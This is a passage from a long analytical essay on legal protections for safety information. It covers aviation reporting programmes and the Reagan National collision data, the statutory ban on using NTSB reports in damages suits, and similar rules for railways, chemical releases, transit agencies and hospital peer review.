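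American experience is a rough test of whether the threat of discovery deters organisations from sharing safety data. Airlines have had no assured privilege since ASAP began, and the Lexington ruling made the risk plain, yet ASIAS membership grew sixfold between 2012 and 2024. The threat evidently did not keep organisations out, although more than 150 of the participants in 2024 were general aviation groups rather than airlines. Membership is also a poor measure of how frankly employees write. The growth began in the year Congress passed section 44735, so protection from public-records requests may have been enough to reassure the airlines.

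Evidence that these programmes prevent accidents is weaker still. Wiszniowski credited confidential reporting and joint investigations with dramatic improvements, and pointed out that North American commercial aviation had not had a fatal accident since February 2009. But that period was only about two years, fatal crashes were already rare, and airlines were also changing their equipment and training.

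No study appears to have isolated the effect of ASAP, FOQA or ASIAS on accidents. That would require comparing airlines that joined with similar airlines that did not, but few large airlines have stayed out, and a single crash could reverse the result. It would be easier to trace individual warnings and check whether anyone acted on them and whether the hazard then became less common. The crash near Reagan National Airport allows this kind of check because investigators went back through the data to find out what each organisation could have known.

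### The warnings before the Reagan National collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner was approaching runway 33, and a published helicopter route crossed its path. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath, and the gap was smaller further out over the water.

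The NTSB formed a special group to find out what safety data had existed. The table gives its main counts of encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls, among 16,116 reports | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 close calls, among 520 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
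| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls, among 172,518 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | Public |
| FOQA recorder data | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 automatic instructions to climb, descend or level off | Each airline, ASIAS |
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS |

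An airplane and a helicopter may legally pass within a mile of each other if a pilot can see the other aircraft and keeps clear of it, and the radar count does not show when that was happening. In a much smaller group of 85 encounters, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The number of ASAP reports was also 85, by coincidence. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), the safety data group's chairman, told the board that successive estimates of these encounters had conflicted. The FAA had no standard definition of aircraft being too close.

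Some warnings were specific. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to NASA's system that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane during an approach along the river, with no warning from air traffic control. The pilot suggested separating river traffic from arriving aircraft, perhaps by timing the approaches. NASA's database is public, so confidentiality did not hide this report.

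Other data were misleading. Collision-avoidance equipment issued instructions to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the equipment suppresses these instructions close to the ground, where the helicopter route and the approach to runway 33 met. Although it still gives milder traffic alerts at lower altitudes, about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record those for FOQA. An analyst relying on the airlines' pooled recorder data would have had little reason to single out runway 33.

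### Who could have acted on them

PSA belonged to ASIAS, reviewed its data monthly and had an ASAP committee, but it did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. New data took three to six months to reach its ASIAS dashboards. The airline also could not see the FAA's radar analyses, which measured how close aircraft came to each other. The pilots' and controllers' unions, which sat on the committees that reviewed voluntary reports, told investigators they had not detected the danger either.

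The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Its own reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. Civilian helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that simply notifying operators would have done some good.

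The FAA had the fullest access but also missed the risk. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They looked mostly for broken rules and did not normally search the voluntary reports for matching accounts. Staff at the airport's control tower, however, used safety reports to identify a hotspot where the aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted them.

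The NTSB concluded that "limited access to and use of" the proximity data had hindered industry and government in identifying the hazard. It also included the FAA's failure to regularly review available data in its finding of probable cause.

Of the two problems, failure to use the data seems to have mattered more. The FAA owned the radar records, and no promise to an airline prevented the agency from counting close encounters or publishing the totals. It began using such data to look for conflicts between helicopter and airplane routes only after the crash. The FAA had also received the protected reports.

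Confidentiality reduced the number of people who might have noticed what the FAA missed. Under a 2012 memorandum, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific airline accidents, and the programme's executive board must approve each request and any publication of the results. The NTSB therefore could not search the pooled data for hazards that had not yet caused an accident. Even after the collision, it received only high-level summaries of the ASAP reports. These limits come from the agreements under which ASIAS operates. Section 44735 does not require them, since it exempts de-identified information from its ban on disclosure.

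### The ALERT Act's provisions on close encounters

The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of these encounters and their locations. It also asked the FAA to notify the operators involved while the relevant records still exist. The House of Representatives took up both ideas in the ALERT Act, according to the House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026).

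Section 122 of the bill would create a working group to recommend the definition. The group would include airlines, helicopter operators, unions and NASA, with a non-voting member from the NTSB. It would also publish aggregated information about all encounters, including dates and locations. Section 123 would make the FAA notify the parties to each close encounter, send de-identified data to ASIAS and report to Congress every year on where encounters occur and what it has done about them.

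The data collected under section 123 could be used only for safety assurance and risk management. This use restriction would reassure a helicopter operator worried that a notice might lead to a fine. The committee's summary does not specify whether the restriction would also stop an injured passenger from using the data in court, the question that sections 40123 and 44735 left to judges.

Congress has not yet enacted these provisions. The Senate passed its own bill, the ROTOR Act, with stricter rules on equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), the House voted 264 to 133 for the Senate bill in February, one vote short of the two-thirds required under the procedure it used. The House later passed the ALERT Act instead, and negotiators have been working on a compromise since the spring.

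On November 17, 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement on the equipment that civilian aircraft must carry. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, and does not mention what would happen to the close-encounter provisions. Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. If it does not, lawmakers will have to start again in the next Congress.

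## Keeping accident investigation reports out of damages suits

The NTSB's report on the collision near Reagan National Airport is public, but people who sue over the crash may not show it to a jury. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), no part of a Board report on an accident "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" arising from anything the report mentions. The text covers only damages suits, so it does not stop a prosecutor or a regulator from relying on a report.

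### The companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees. According to its *The Party System*, each year it investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents involving railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and valve, so it brings in outside organisations as "parties" to an investigation. The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others from the companies, unions and agencies whose people or products were involved.

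Those companies are often the ones suspected of causing the accident. In September 1996 the cargo of Federal Express Flight 1406 caught fire, and the crew made an emergency landing before the fire destroyed the aircraft. Investigators soon suspected a DNA synthesizer, a laboratory machine, and the Board invited its owner, Chiron, and its manufacturer, PerSeptive, to take part. Edwards (1999), a federal appeals judge, explains such invitations in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board*. The companies can tell investigators how the product works and may learn how to make it safer, while victims can rarely help in either way.

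Parties to an NTSB investigation supply information, join technical groups and may submit their own proposed finding on the cause. They also sign a statement that they have joined to give technical help and not to prepare for litigation. The NTSB form bars anyone in a legal position, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, from acting for a party. This excludes the companies' lawyers as well as the victims', but the companies' engineers can still take part. A trial court once ordered the NTSB to let a representative of a person killed in a crash observe an investigation to which it had invited the manufacturers, but the Tenth Circuit reversed the order in a 1990 opinion by Judge Brorby.

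Green and Pounian (2016), two lawyers at a firm that represents crash victims, object in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial* that the Board depends on the companies that victims are likely to sue. But *Safety in the Skies*, RAND's review of the Board's methods, found that the party system works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation or appear to.

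### The price of publication

The ban on using accident reports in court began as part of a bargain to get them published. In 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air accidents but let it decide what to make public. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018), by a Justice Department lawyer, recounts that the Commerce Department stopped issuing full reports after a few drew protests from the industry. Officials argued that they could not compel witnesses to testify, and that pilots would not talk if the results became public. They also feared that published findings would be used in lawsuits and drive young airlines and manufacturers out of business.

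The 1931 crash that killed Knute Rockne, a famous college football coach, made this position untenable. Investigators issued conflicting explanations, then found a defect common to all aircraft of that type and took them out of passenger service without telling the public why. In 1934 Congress required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal accident and gave the department the power to subpoena witnesses. As a compromise, it barred the use of the reports in lawsuits.

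Congress repeated the ban in the transport statutes of 1958, 1966 and 1975, and the present wording dates from a recodification in 1994. The schemes for pilots' reports and airline data offer confidentiality so that regulators can learn more, while the 1934 bargain also gave the public more information.

### The Board's report and the investigators' reports

For decades, judges disagreed about which investigation documents the ban covered. Appeals courts in the 1950s and 1960s admitted material such as an investigator's account of the wreckage, describing facts as an exception to the statute. Edwards concludes that these courts had mistaken investigators' reports for reports of the Board. In 1975 the Board amended its regulations to distinguish the two kinds of report.

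The NTSB's rules are in Part 835 of its regulations, *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014). A *Board accident report* contains the Board's conclusions, including the probable cause, and no part of it may be used in a damages suit, even the passages that only describe what happened. A *factual accident report* contains what an investigator found, and no statute keeps it out of court. In a major investigation, the head of each technical group writes a factual accident report.

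Investigators can also testify, because they may be the only people who saw the wreckage before anyone moved it. But the Board's general counsel must approve, and serving employees testify by deposition or written answers, never in the courtroom. They may describe only first-hand information that is not reasonably available elsewhere. They may refresh their memories from their own factual reports, but not from the Board's report.

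NTSB investigators also may not give opinions when they testify. The Board relies heavily on those opinions when it decides on a cause, so a jury that heard them might in effect hear the Board's conclusions. Litigants therefore have to hire their own experts. Former employees may appear in court, but NTSB rules still limit what they can say.

### How far the ban reaches

On July 19, 1989, a fan disk in an engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the aircraft lost all hydraulic power. It crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board. The plaintiffs wanted to use the Board's report at trial, relying on a Colorado ruling from the same year about a crash at Stapleton airport. That ruling had admitted all of such a report except the probable cause findings.

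Judge Conlon (1991), in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, excluded the whole report because the statute said "no part" and the Colorado court had relied on an earlier decision about investigators' testimony, which the regulations treat differently. The judge also considered that the exception could put almost all of the Board's reasoning before the jury and turn the trial into an argument about the Board's investigation. The finding on probable cause filled only one paragraph of the 123-page report, and the ordinary rules of evidence allow courts to admit official investigators' opinions as well as their observations.

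The D.C. Circuit took the same view in the case of the DNA synthesizer. Federal Express had sued Chiron and PerSeptive over the fire, and the two companies asked the NTSB for the flight's cargo list. They hoped to find another possible cause and persuade the Board to change its report. The Board refused, partly because Federal Express considered the list a trade secret. The court dismissed the companies' challenge because they had suffered no injury that it could remedy. The report could not be used as evidence against them, and being a party to the investigation gave them no right to the Board's information. Edwards added that they could seek the information they needed through ordinary discovery in the Federal Express suit.

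The words "or used" extend the ban well beyond evidence shown to a jury. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* (2022), a federal court in Washington state struck out both a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. According to the law firm Schnader's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the disputed passage said that signs of a failing bond in a helicopter part appeared early enough for the required inspections to have caught them. The side using the report called this a factual finding, but the court held that it went beyond fact. The passage is also very close to what a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case.

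Rosa describes courts applying the ban at other stages. In 2013 a federal court in Georgia struck out allegations that plaintiffs had taken from the Board's findings, and refused to let them reword the passages to omit the NTSB's name. In 2018 a federal court in Louisiana struck out a report that one defendant had merely attached to a request for another's phone records.

The Louisiana report was in a newer format. The NTSB used to issue a factual report and a separate report on probable cause for most aviation accidents, but by 2018 it was in many cases combining the two into one "final report". Because a combined report contains the Board's conclusions, the ban covers its facts too. Schnader's lawyers make the same complaint about the *Olympic Air* report. The Board could largely solve this problem without a change in the statute by publishing the facts separately.

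The ban also depends on someone raising it. In an Arizona case over the crash of a home-built aircraft, apparently nobody mentioned section 1154(b), and an expert told the jury about the Board's finding on the cause. In a Mississippi pipeline case, the court excluded an expert because the expert's conclusions differed from the Board's. Both sides had quoted the Board's finding in their briefs.

### Proving the case without the report

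In the case of the patient whose hip broke when the hospital's helicopter landed hard, the patient's lawyer can read the NTSB's report online and learn that investigators blamed a worn hydraulic line. The lawyer can then demand the maintenance log from the hospital, question the mechanics under oath and ask to depose the investigator who examined the line. An engineer hired by the patient can study the same evidence and tell the jury that the line failed, but cannot support that opinion by saying that the NTSB agrees.

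This costs money, and factual reports only partly reduce the expense. In 2012, a train derailment in New Jersey released toxic chemicals. One plaintiff had no expert and relied on the investigators' factual reports. The defendant objected that the reports contained hearsay, meaning statements by people who were not in court to be questioned. The judge went through the disputed passages line by line near the end of the trial. The jury found for the plaintiff and awarded $500.

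Factual reports can also contain material from the companies being sued. After a Cessna crash in South Dakota in 2000, the NTSB sent the engines to their manufacturer, which concluded that they had been working properly. By the time of the trial, the manufacturer was a defendant. The judge called the manufacturer's analysis a self-serving statement and ordered the parties to remove it from the Board's factual report, but admitted the work of the Board's own laboratory.

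Delay can harm plaintiffs more than the ban does. The NTSB often holds the wreckage, and parties to its investigation need its permission before they give investigative information to outsiders. These delays do not extend the deadline for suing. Rosa cites a 2013 crash in Texas after which the Board tested a substance that had blocked the fuel supply. The public file held sixteen pages and two photographs, so the plaintiff's lawyer requested the test data in the autumn of 2015. Two years later, 200 other requests were still ahead of that one.

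The NTSB sometimes gives way in disputes over sharing investigation material. When the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in 2015 with all 33 crew, the owner said NTSB rules prevented it from giving the families' lawyers what it had given investigators. The judge asked what entitled an executive agency to tell a court how to run its cases. After one of the families' lawyers spoke to the NTSB's chairman, the NTSB let the owner hand over the material under a court order limiting its use. The families settled their suits before the NTSB published its report.

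### Cockpit recordings and the international standard

Congress treats cockpit recordings almost the opposite way from reports. A companion section, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, bars the Board from releasing a recording but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

Under section 1154(a), a judge may order disclosure of the recording only if the published transcript and any further parts disclosed in the lawsuit would not give the litigant enough information for a fair trial, and the recording is needed to supply what is missing. The judge must then limit its use to that case and access to people who need it. The jury may hear the recording, but the court has to keep it under seal. Congress extended these rules in 2000 to recorders on trains, ships and other surface vehicles, and in 2018 to still images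 from video recorders.

A recording is therefore hard to obtain but usable once a judge allows it. The Flight Safety Foundation wants the same arrangement for airlines' safety data.

The international standard is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The Annex also directs governments not to release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to present and future investigations. Judges apply a similar balancing test under section 1154(a), but not under section 1154(b).

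### Candour, impartiality and the jury

The oldest argument for the ban is that it makes witnesses more candid. This is a better argument for keeping reports secret than for keeping them out of court, because a pilot who fears dismissal has as much to fear from a published report as from a trial. Investigators have also been able to compel testimony since 1934. The ban may make manufacturers more willing to discuss an embarrassing theory with the Board, since a jury cannot be told that the Board endorsed it, but whether manufacturers behave this way is unknown.

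Protecting the Board's impartiality is a better reason to keep its reports out of damages suits. A Senate committee said in 1974 that it wanted to keep the Board "free of the entanglement of such suits". Chiron and PerSeptive tried to change an official finding for the sake of a lawsuit, which is the kind of entanglement the committee had in mind. If juries could see the Board's reports, every company in an investigation would have the same incentive, and excluding victims from the investigation would be much harder to defend.

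The ban also makes up for the lack of an appeal against the Board's findings. The Board blamed a pilot, Georgina Joshi, for a 2006 crash in Indiana that killed all five people aboard. Her father hired engineers to reconstruct the accident and argued that a second aircraft had contributed to it, but the Board refused to reconsider. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the Board's reports because they had no legal consequences. Green and Pounian criticise this result for denying victims an independent check on the Board. Their criticism would be much stronger if the Board's finding could also decide a lawsuit.

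Courts have said since 1951 that the ban leaves the jury free to reach its own conclusion. That freedom matters because the Board looks for causes, while a court usually has to decide whether someone was at fault. In the Georgia case, the Board had found that an air traffic controller contributed to a fatal crash by not telling the pilot about precipitation. After a trial, the judge ruled that the controller had acted reasonably in passing on three weather reports from other pilots.

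The main objection to the ban is that jurors lose what may be the most thorough account of the accident, which taxpayers have already paid for, and have to choose between experts hired by the two sides. This is hardest on people with small claims, since an expert may cost more than they can hope to recover. But the ban does not always favour defendants, since a dead pilot's family benefits from keeping out a report in which the Board blames the pilot.

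Repeal might change less than either side expects, because judges often exclude official reports that no such statute covers. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, the trial judge excluded a presidential commission's report. Much of it repeated what others had told the commission, and the judge did not intend to spend much time separating the admissible parts from the rest.

### The same rule for railways, chemical plants and cyberattacks

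The railway version of this rule, the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* (49 U.S.C. 20903), dates from an act of May 1910, 24 years before the aviation ban. Congress has since used similar language for several kinds of investigation, but the wording differs in ways that affect what a litigant can do.

| Investigation | Whose report | What the rule forbids in a damages suit |
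|---|---|---|
| Aviation and other NTSB accidents | The Board's | Admitting or using any part |
| Railway accidents | The railway's own, and the Transportation Secretary's | Using any part |
| Chemical releases | The Chemical Safety Board's | Admitting or using its conclusions, findings or recommendations |
| Cyberattacks (2023 proposal) | The Cyber Safety Review Board's | Admitting any part |

The railway rule is the broadest in one respect, because it covers reports that the railway itself files. Unlike an NTSB report, which is an outsider's opinion of what went wrong, a railway's report is the defendant's own account, which a plaintiff could otherwise quote against it. The Chemical Safety Board's *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* (2001) closely follows the NTSB's rules, including the bans on employees giving opinions or appearing in court.

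The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up under a 2021 executive order to study major cyberattacks. In 2023 it proposed legislation that would establish it by statute and give it subpoena power. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, published by CISA, the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency, would keep the board's reports out of evidence in damages suits but omits the words "or used". A court could read that omission as allowing an expert to rely on a report, which the *Olympic Air* court did not allow.

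The proposal would also protect documents that a company gives the board voluntarily, even after a request. Litigants could not obtain the submission or any papers written solely to prepare it, and governments could not base enforcement against the company solely on what it had volunteered. The company would lose these protections if the board had to issue a subpoena. Records that the company had made for other purposes would stay open to discovery in either case. The NTSB statute offers no similar reward for cooperation, although a company that wants to influence an NTSB investigation already has a reason to join it.

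### Transit safety plans and selective waiver

In 2012 Congress required public transit agencies to plan for safety more rigorously and asked for advice on whether they should be able to withhold the resulting records in lawsuits. The National Academies' response, *Admissibility and Availability of Transit Safety Planning Records*, acknowledges how little is known about the question. Some transit agencies told the committee that they would plan better if nobody could use the records against them at trial. Plaintiffs' lawyers and union officials replied that protection would weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits and make it harder for injured people to prove their claims.

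The committee found no strong evidence that safety planning leads to safer outcomes or that legal protection leads to better planning, and mixed evidence that lawsuits deter unsafe behaviour. It still recommended making the records inadmissible, mainly because Congress had already protected similar records for highways and passenger railways and the committee saw no compelling reason to treat transit differently. This argument for consistency gives no independent support to the earlier protections.

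The committee did not want to restrict access under public-records laws. State highway agencies had worked for decades under a federal rule that protects their safety data from discovery but not from public-records requests. The committee thought this experience suggested that agencies can plan well even when plaintiffs can obtain the records. Members disagreed about whether transit agencies needed protection from discovery as well. They agreed that agencies should have to show regulators and the public that their planning was rigorous, and that records made before the new rule should get no protection.

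They also opposed letting an agency waive the ban for particular records or lawsuits. An agency could otherwise show the jury a careful plan when it had one, and invoke the ban when its records showed that it had known of a hazard and done nothing. The committee therefore wanted the rule to bind every side, including the agency. A state whose agencies preferred to defend themselves with their records could opt out only by passing a law that applied to all its agencies.

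## State privileges for medical peer review

Hospitals rely on doctors to judge one another's work, in a process called peer review. A committee may look into a death after surgery, or decide whether a surgeon applying to work at the hospital is competent. Its members usually work at the hospital themselves. *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) cites a survey in which 87% of hospitals used outside reviewers for less than 1% of their reviews.

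The committee may recommend training or supervision, or end the doctor's right to practise at the hospital. Hospitals call that right "clinical privileges", a term unrelated to evidentiary privileges. After a harsh review, a doctor who has lost clinical privileges may sue the colleagues responsible, and an injured patient may demand the committee's minutes for a malpractice suit.

In 1970 the *Bredice* court protected the minutes of hospital peer review meetings without a statute, and nearly every state now protects them by statute. These statutes go further than the ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits, because they also prevent the patient's lawyer from reading the documents. Hospitals must hold peer reviews to keep their accreditation and to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, so the case for the statutes depends on whether they make participants more candid.

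### How North Carolina's statute works

After a surgeon cuts a patient's bile duct during a routine gallbladder operation, a hospital committee might read the chart, question the anaesthetist and conclude that the surgeon needs supervision. If the patient then sued in North Carolina, the law reproduced in Horty, Springer & Mattern's *North Carolina Peer Review Statute* would decide what the patient could learn.

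The hospital must first show that the group was a "medical review committee". The group's purpose must be to evaluate the quality, cost or necessity of care, including deciding which doctors may practise. Committees of the medical staff and of professional societies qualify. Any other hospital committee qualifies if the governing board or medical staff created it or adopted the written procedures it follows.

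A hospital that claims the privilege has to prove that it applies, either with sworn statements about the particular documents or by letting the judge read them in private. Justia's summary of *Hammond v. Saini* (2014) describes a hospital that failed to do so. After a fire during surgery burned a patient, the hospital refused to hand over documents that it said were privileged. The trial court ordered it to produce them, and the appeals court agreed because the hospital had not shown that the statute covered them.

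If the committee qualifies, the statute covers its proceedings, the records it produces and the materials it considers. The patient cannot obtain the minutes or the recommendation in discovery or use them at trial, and the public cannot get them through a records request. But the bar on discovery applies only to civil suits against hospitals and other health care providers over matters that the committee reviewed, and the provision does not mention criminal cases.

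Within those limits the privilege is strong. UNC School of Government's *Medical Review Committee Privilege FAQs* cites a 1987 ruling that the privilege applies even to a suit alleging that a committee did its work negligently. Fox Rothschild's *Court Bolsters Strength of Medical Review Privilege* (2016) describes *Estate of Ray v. Forgy*, in which the plaintiff accused a hospital of negligence in letting a doctor practise there. The trial court ordered the hospital to produce hundreds of documents about the doctor and how it had checked the doctor's credentials. The Court of Appeals reversed the order, even though those documents were probably the best evidence of what the hospital had known. In a 1999 decision that Petcavich (2022) quotes, the state's supreme court also put the committees' confidentiality ahead of the public's interest in seeing court records.

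Similarly, the statute does not require anyone who attended the meeting to testify about what the committee heard or concluded. The anaesthetist in the example can describe the operation to a jury, but the patient's lawyer cannot ask what the anaesthetist told the committee.

The patient can still get the chart, because records "otherwise available" do not become privileged when a committee looks at them. The same rule applies to what people know. In a 2005 North Carolina case, a doctor had to answer questions about his own drug abuse, although a committee had considered it, because he knew about it firsthand. The patient's lawyer could also ask the surgeon under oath about earlier injuries to other patients.

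The hospital can also send the committee's work to an accrediting body or a patient safety organization without losing the protection. Sharing a document with outsiders can otherwise waive a privilege. *Patient Safety Data Sharing and Protection From Legal Discovery* examines this risk for hospitals that want to learn from one another's errors. North Carolina's statute has no clause on who, if anyone, may deliberately waive the privilege.

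### Differences between states

Every state except New Jersey has a statute protecting peer-review information, according to Butler Snow's *A Fifty-State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege*. Whether New Jersey is an exception depends on the definition used. Khaled John Klele, a New Jersey lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Peer Review Protection Varies by State*, says the state has a limited privilege.

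The statutes differ most in their exceptions. Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) compared the laws in force in the mid-1990s. Maryland protected a committee's records, while Vermont also barred people who had attended its meetings from testifying about them. Some states let licensing boards see the records. Many let a doctor obtain the records when suing over the committee's decision. This exception weakens the argument that privilege encourages candour, because a reviewer may worry more about an angry colleague than about a patient's lawyer. Scheutzow also notes that statutes can do little for a reviewer who loses referrals after criticising another doctor.

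Only four states had rules on deliberately waiving the privilege. Indiana and Texas let the peer review committee decide, and New Hampshire let the hospital decide. West Virginia let the doctor under review release the records to anyone, including a newspaper or a patient suing the hospital, so Scheutzow classified the state as having no effective privilege. A hospital that can waive the privilege may use it selectively, which is the problem that worried the National Academies' committee on transit records.

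State courts also disagree about routine safety records. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered a hospital to produce quality assurance and infection control records, and that Nevada's supreme court refused to treat incident reports as privileged. A nurse or doctor usually writes an incident report soon after the event to record what they saw, so it resembles a medical chart more than a committee's judgment. But it may also be the document staff are most reluctant to write if they expect a plaintiff to read it.

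### What the 1986 Act protects

North Carolina's statute also protects committee members from damages if they act without malice or fraud. This immunity does not keep any document secret. Congress created a similar nationwide immunity in the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, mainly because doctors had begun to file antitrust suits against the colleagues who reviewed them.

*Patrick v. Burget* shows why reviewers were afraid of being sued. Timothy Patrick, a doctor in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in a local clinic and opened a competing practice. Most doctors on the staff of the town's only hospital worked for the clinic. After one of the clinic's partners complained about him, the staff recommended ending his right to practise at the hospital. Patrick sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled, as antitrust law requires. An appeals court threw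 out the award, but in 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that such reviews are subject to antitrust law.

The 1986 Act gives reviewers immunity from damages if their decision meets four conditions:

- They reasonably believed that it would further the quality of care.
- They made a reasonable effort to learn the facts.
- They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another fair procedure.
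- They reasonably believed that the facts justified it.

The Act bars a doctor's direct competitors from judging the case, so it would probably not have protected the reviewers in *Patrick*. It also does not apply to civil rights claims or to requests for a court order, such as one for reinstatement. LSU Law Center's *The Federal Peer Review Law* notes that the Act blocks damages but not lawsuits, so a hospital may have to go through a full trial before the judge cancels the award. Even so, doctors rarely defeat the immunity. By 2011, they had succeeded in 17 of 133 attempts, according to Benson and colleagues.

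Congress did not make the records of peer review committees privileged. A reviewer who meets all four conditions may owe the doctor no damages but still have to hand over the committee's minutes.

### Why federal courts refuse the state privilege

A doctor who loses the right to practise at a hospital often sues under federal antitrust or discrimination law. Under Rule 501, federal judges then decide whether a privilege exists, and they often refuse to recognise one for peer review.

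The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to apply Illinois's peer review privilege in *Memorial Hospital for McHenry County v. Shadur* (1981), an antitrust case. The doctor suing the hospital wanted evidence that it had not turned away other doctors whose records were as bad or worse. Only the hospital's files on those doctors were likely to contain that evidence.

A malpractice patient has evidence outside the peer-review file, because an injury in an operating room leaves a chart and witnesses. When a doctor alleges that colleagues used peer review to remove a competitor, the review itself is the alleged wrong, and a privilege would hide most of the proof. The same is true when a doctor alleges racial discrimination. In a discrimination case, *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the Supreme Court rejected a privilege for university tenure files. Relias Media's *Protect Peer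 Review Privileges or Risk Serious Consequences* reports that hospitals typically cannot withhold peer-review records from the other side in federal civil rights suits.

The 1986 Act gives judges another reason to refuse to recognize the privilege, because Congress chose to encourage peer review with immunity rather than a privilege, and excluded civil rights claims even from that immunity.

### *McGehee v. Farber*

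A 2026 North Carolina case shows how much a plaintiff can obtain despite the state privilege. UNC Medical Center treated Tony McGehee for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and discharged him on August 13, 2021. He died the next day. His widow, Paula McGehee, sued three of his doctors for negligence. She demanded documents from the hospital and testimony from other doctors who worked there.

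The trial court granted most of what she asked for. In *McGehee v. Farber*, Collins (2026) reviewed the order for a unanimous panel of the state's Court of Appeals.

| What the plaintiff wanted | Protection claimed | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony about McGehee's care, and about other incidents involving one of the defendants | The state's committee privilege | The doctors must answer, except about what they learned solely through a committee |
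| The hospital's incident report on McGehee's care | The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | The hospital must produce it |
| A spreadsheet of patients' complaints mentioning the same defendant | The privilege between doctor and patient | The hospital must produce it, without protected patient information |

The two sides hardly disagreed about the committee privilege. The plaintiff's lawyer conceded that a doctor need not reveal what came up only in a committee hearing, and the court sent the order back to the trial judge to add that limit.

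A doctor who saw an operation go wrong must describe it, even if they later discussed it in committee, but a doctor who first heard of it at the meeting may refuse. This limit is hard to apply because people do not always remember where they first heard something, and the plaintiff's lawyer cannot check the answer against the minutes.

The larger dispute is over the incident report. The court found that the hospital used such reports for its own quality improvement and had not shown that it created this one to send to a patient safety organization, as the relevant part of the federal Act requires. The defendants have asked the North Carolina Supreme Court to take the case. NC Chamber's *Legal Sidebar* (2026) summarises a brief that the state's business chamber filed shortly before July with hospital and patient-safety groups. In the brief, the groups argue that the appeals court read the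 word "solely" into the federal Act, when it belongs to the state's rule on committees. They warn that hospitals will have to use their safety reports less or risk losing protection for them.

### Florida gives patients the records

Florida's voters took the opposite approach in 2004 when they approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution. It gives patients access to any record of an adverse medical incident that a hospital or doctor made or received in the course of business. Because a state constitution outranks a state statute, patients can obtain records that the legislature meant to protect. A lawyer named Prokop told Relias Media that malpractice plaintiffs use the amendment to collect records of incidents, including ones not directly related to their own claims.

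Hospitals' lawyers see that as a misuse of the right, but other incidents can be highly relevant. If a surgeon has injured four earlier patients in the same way, records of those injuries may show that the hospital should have stepped in. The plaintiff in *Estate of Ray* wanted evidence of this kind but could not get it.

The argument against the amendment, as in *Bredice*, is that exposure makes doctors less candid about colleagues' mistakes. This would hurt future patients, while the first to benefit from the amendment would be people who have already been harmed.

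Benson and colleagues reject this argument and would abolish every privilege and immunity for peer review in all states. They think secrecy lets a committee punish a rival or a whistleblower with little fear of challenge, or protect a friend without outsiders finding out. They write that two heart specialists at Redding Medical Center in California performed many unnecessary operations between 1992 and 2002, while administrators blocked peer review despite other doctors' warnings. If reviews were public, hospitals would face lawsuits from patients for keeping dangerous doctors, and would hire independent reviewers to make their decisions more credible.

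Redding supports only part of this argument. The privilege did not conceal a damning review there, because no review took place. It may have made the lack of review harder to notice, because outsiders are used to seeing nothing from peer review. The paper also concedes that its plan would make peer review more expensive and discourage hospital doctors from serving as reviewers, which it presents as an advantage.

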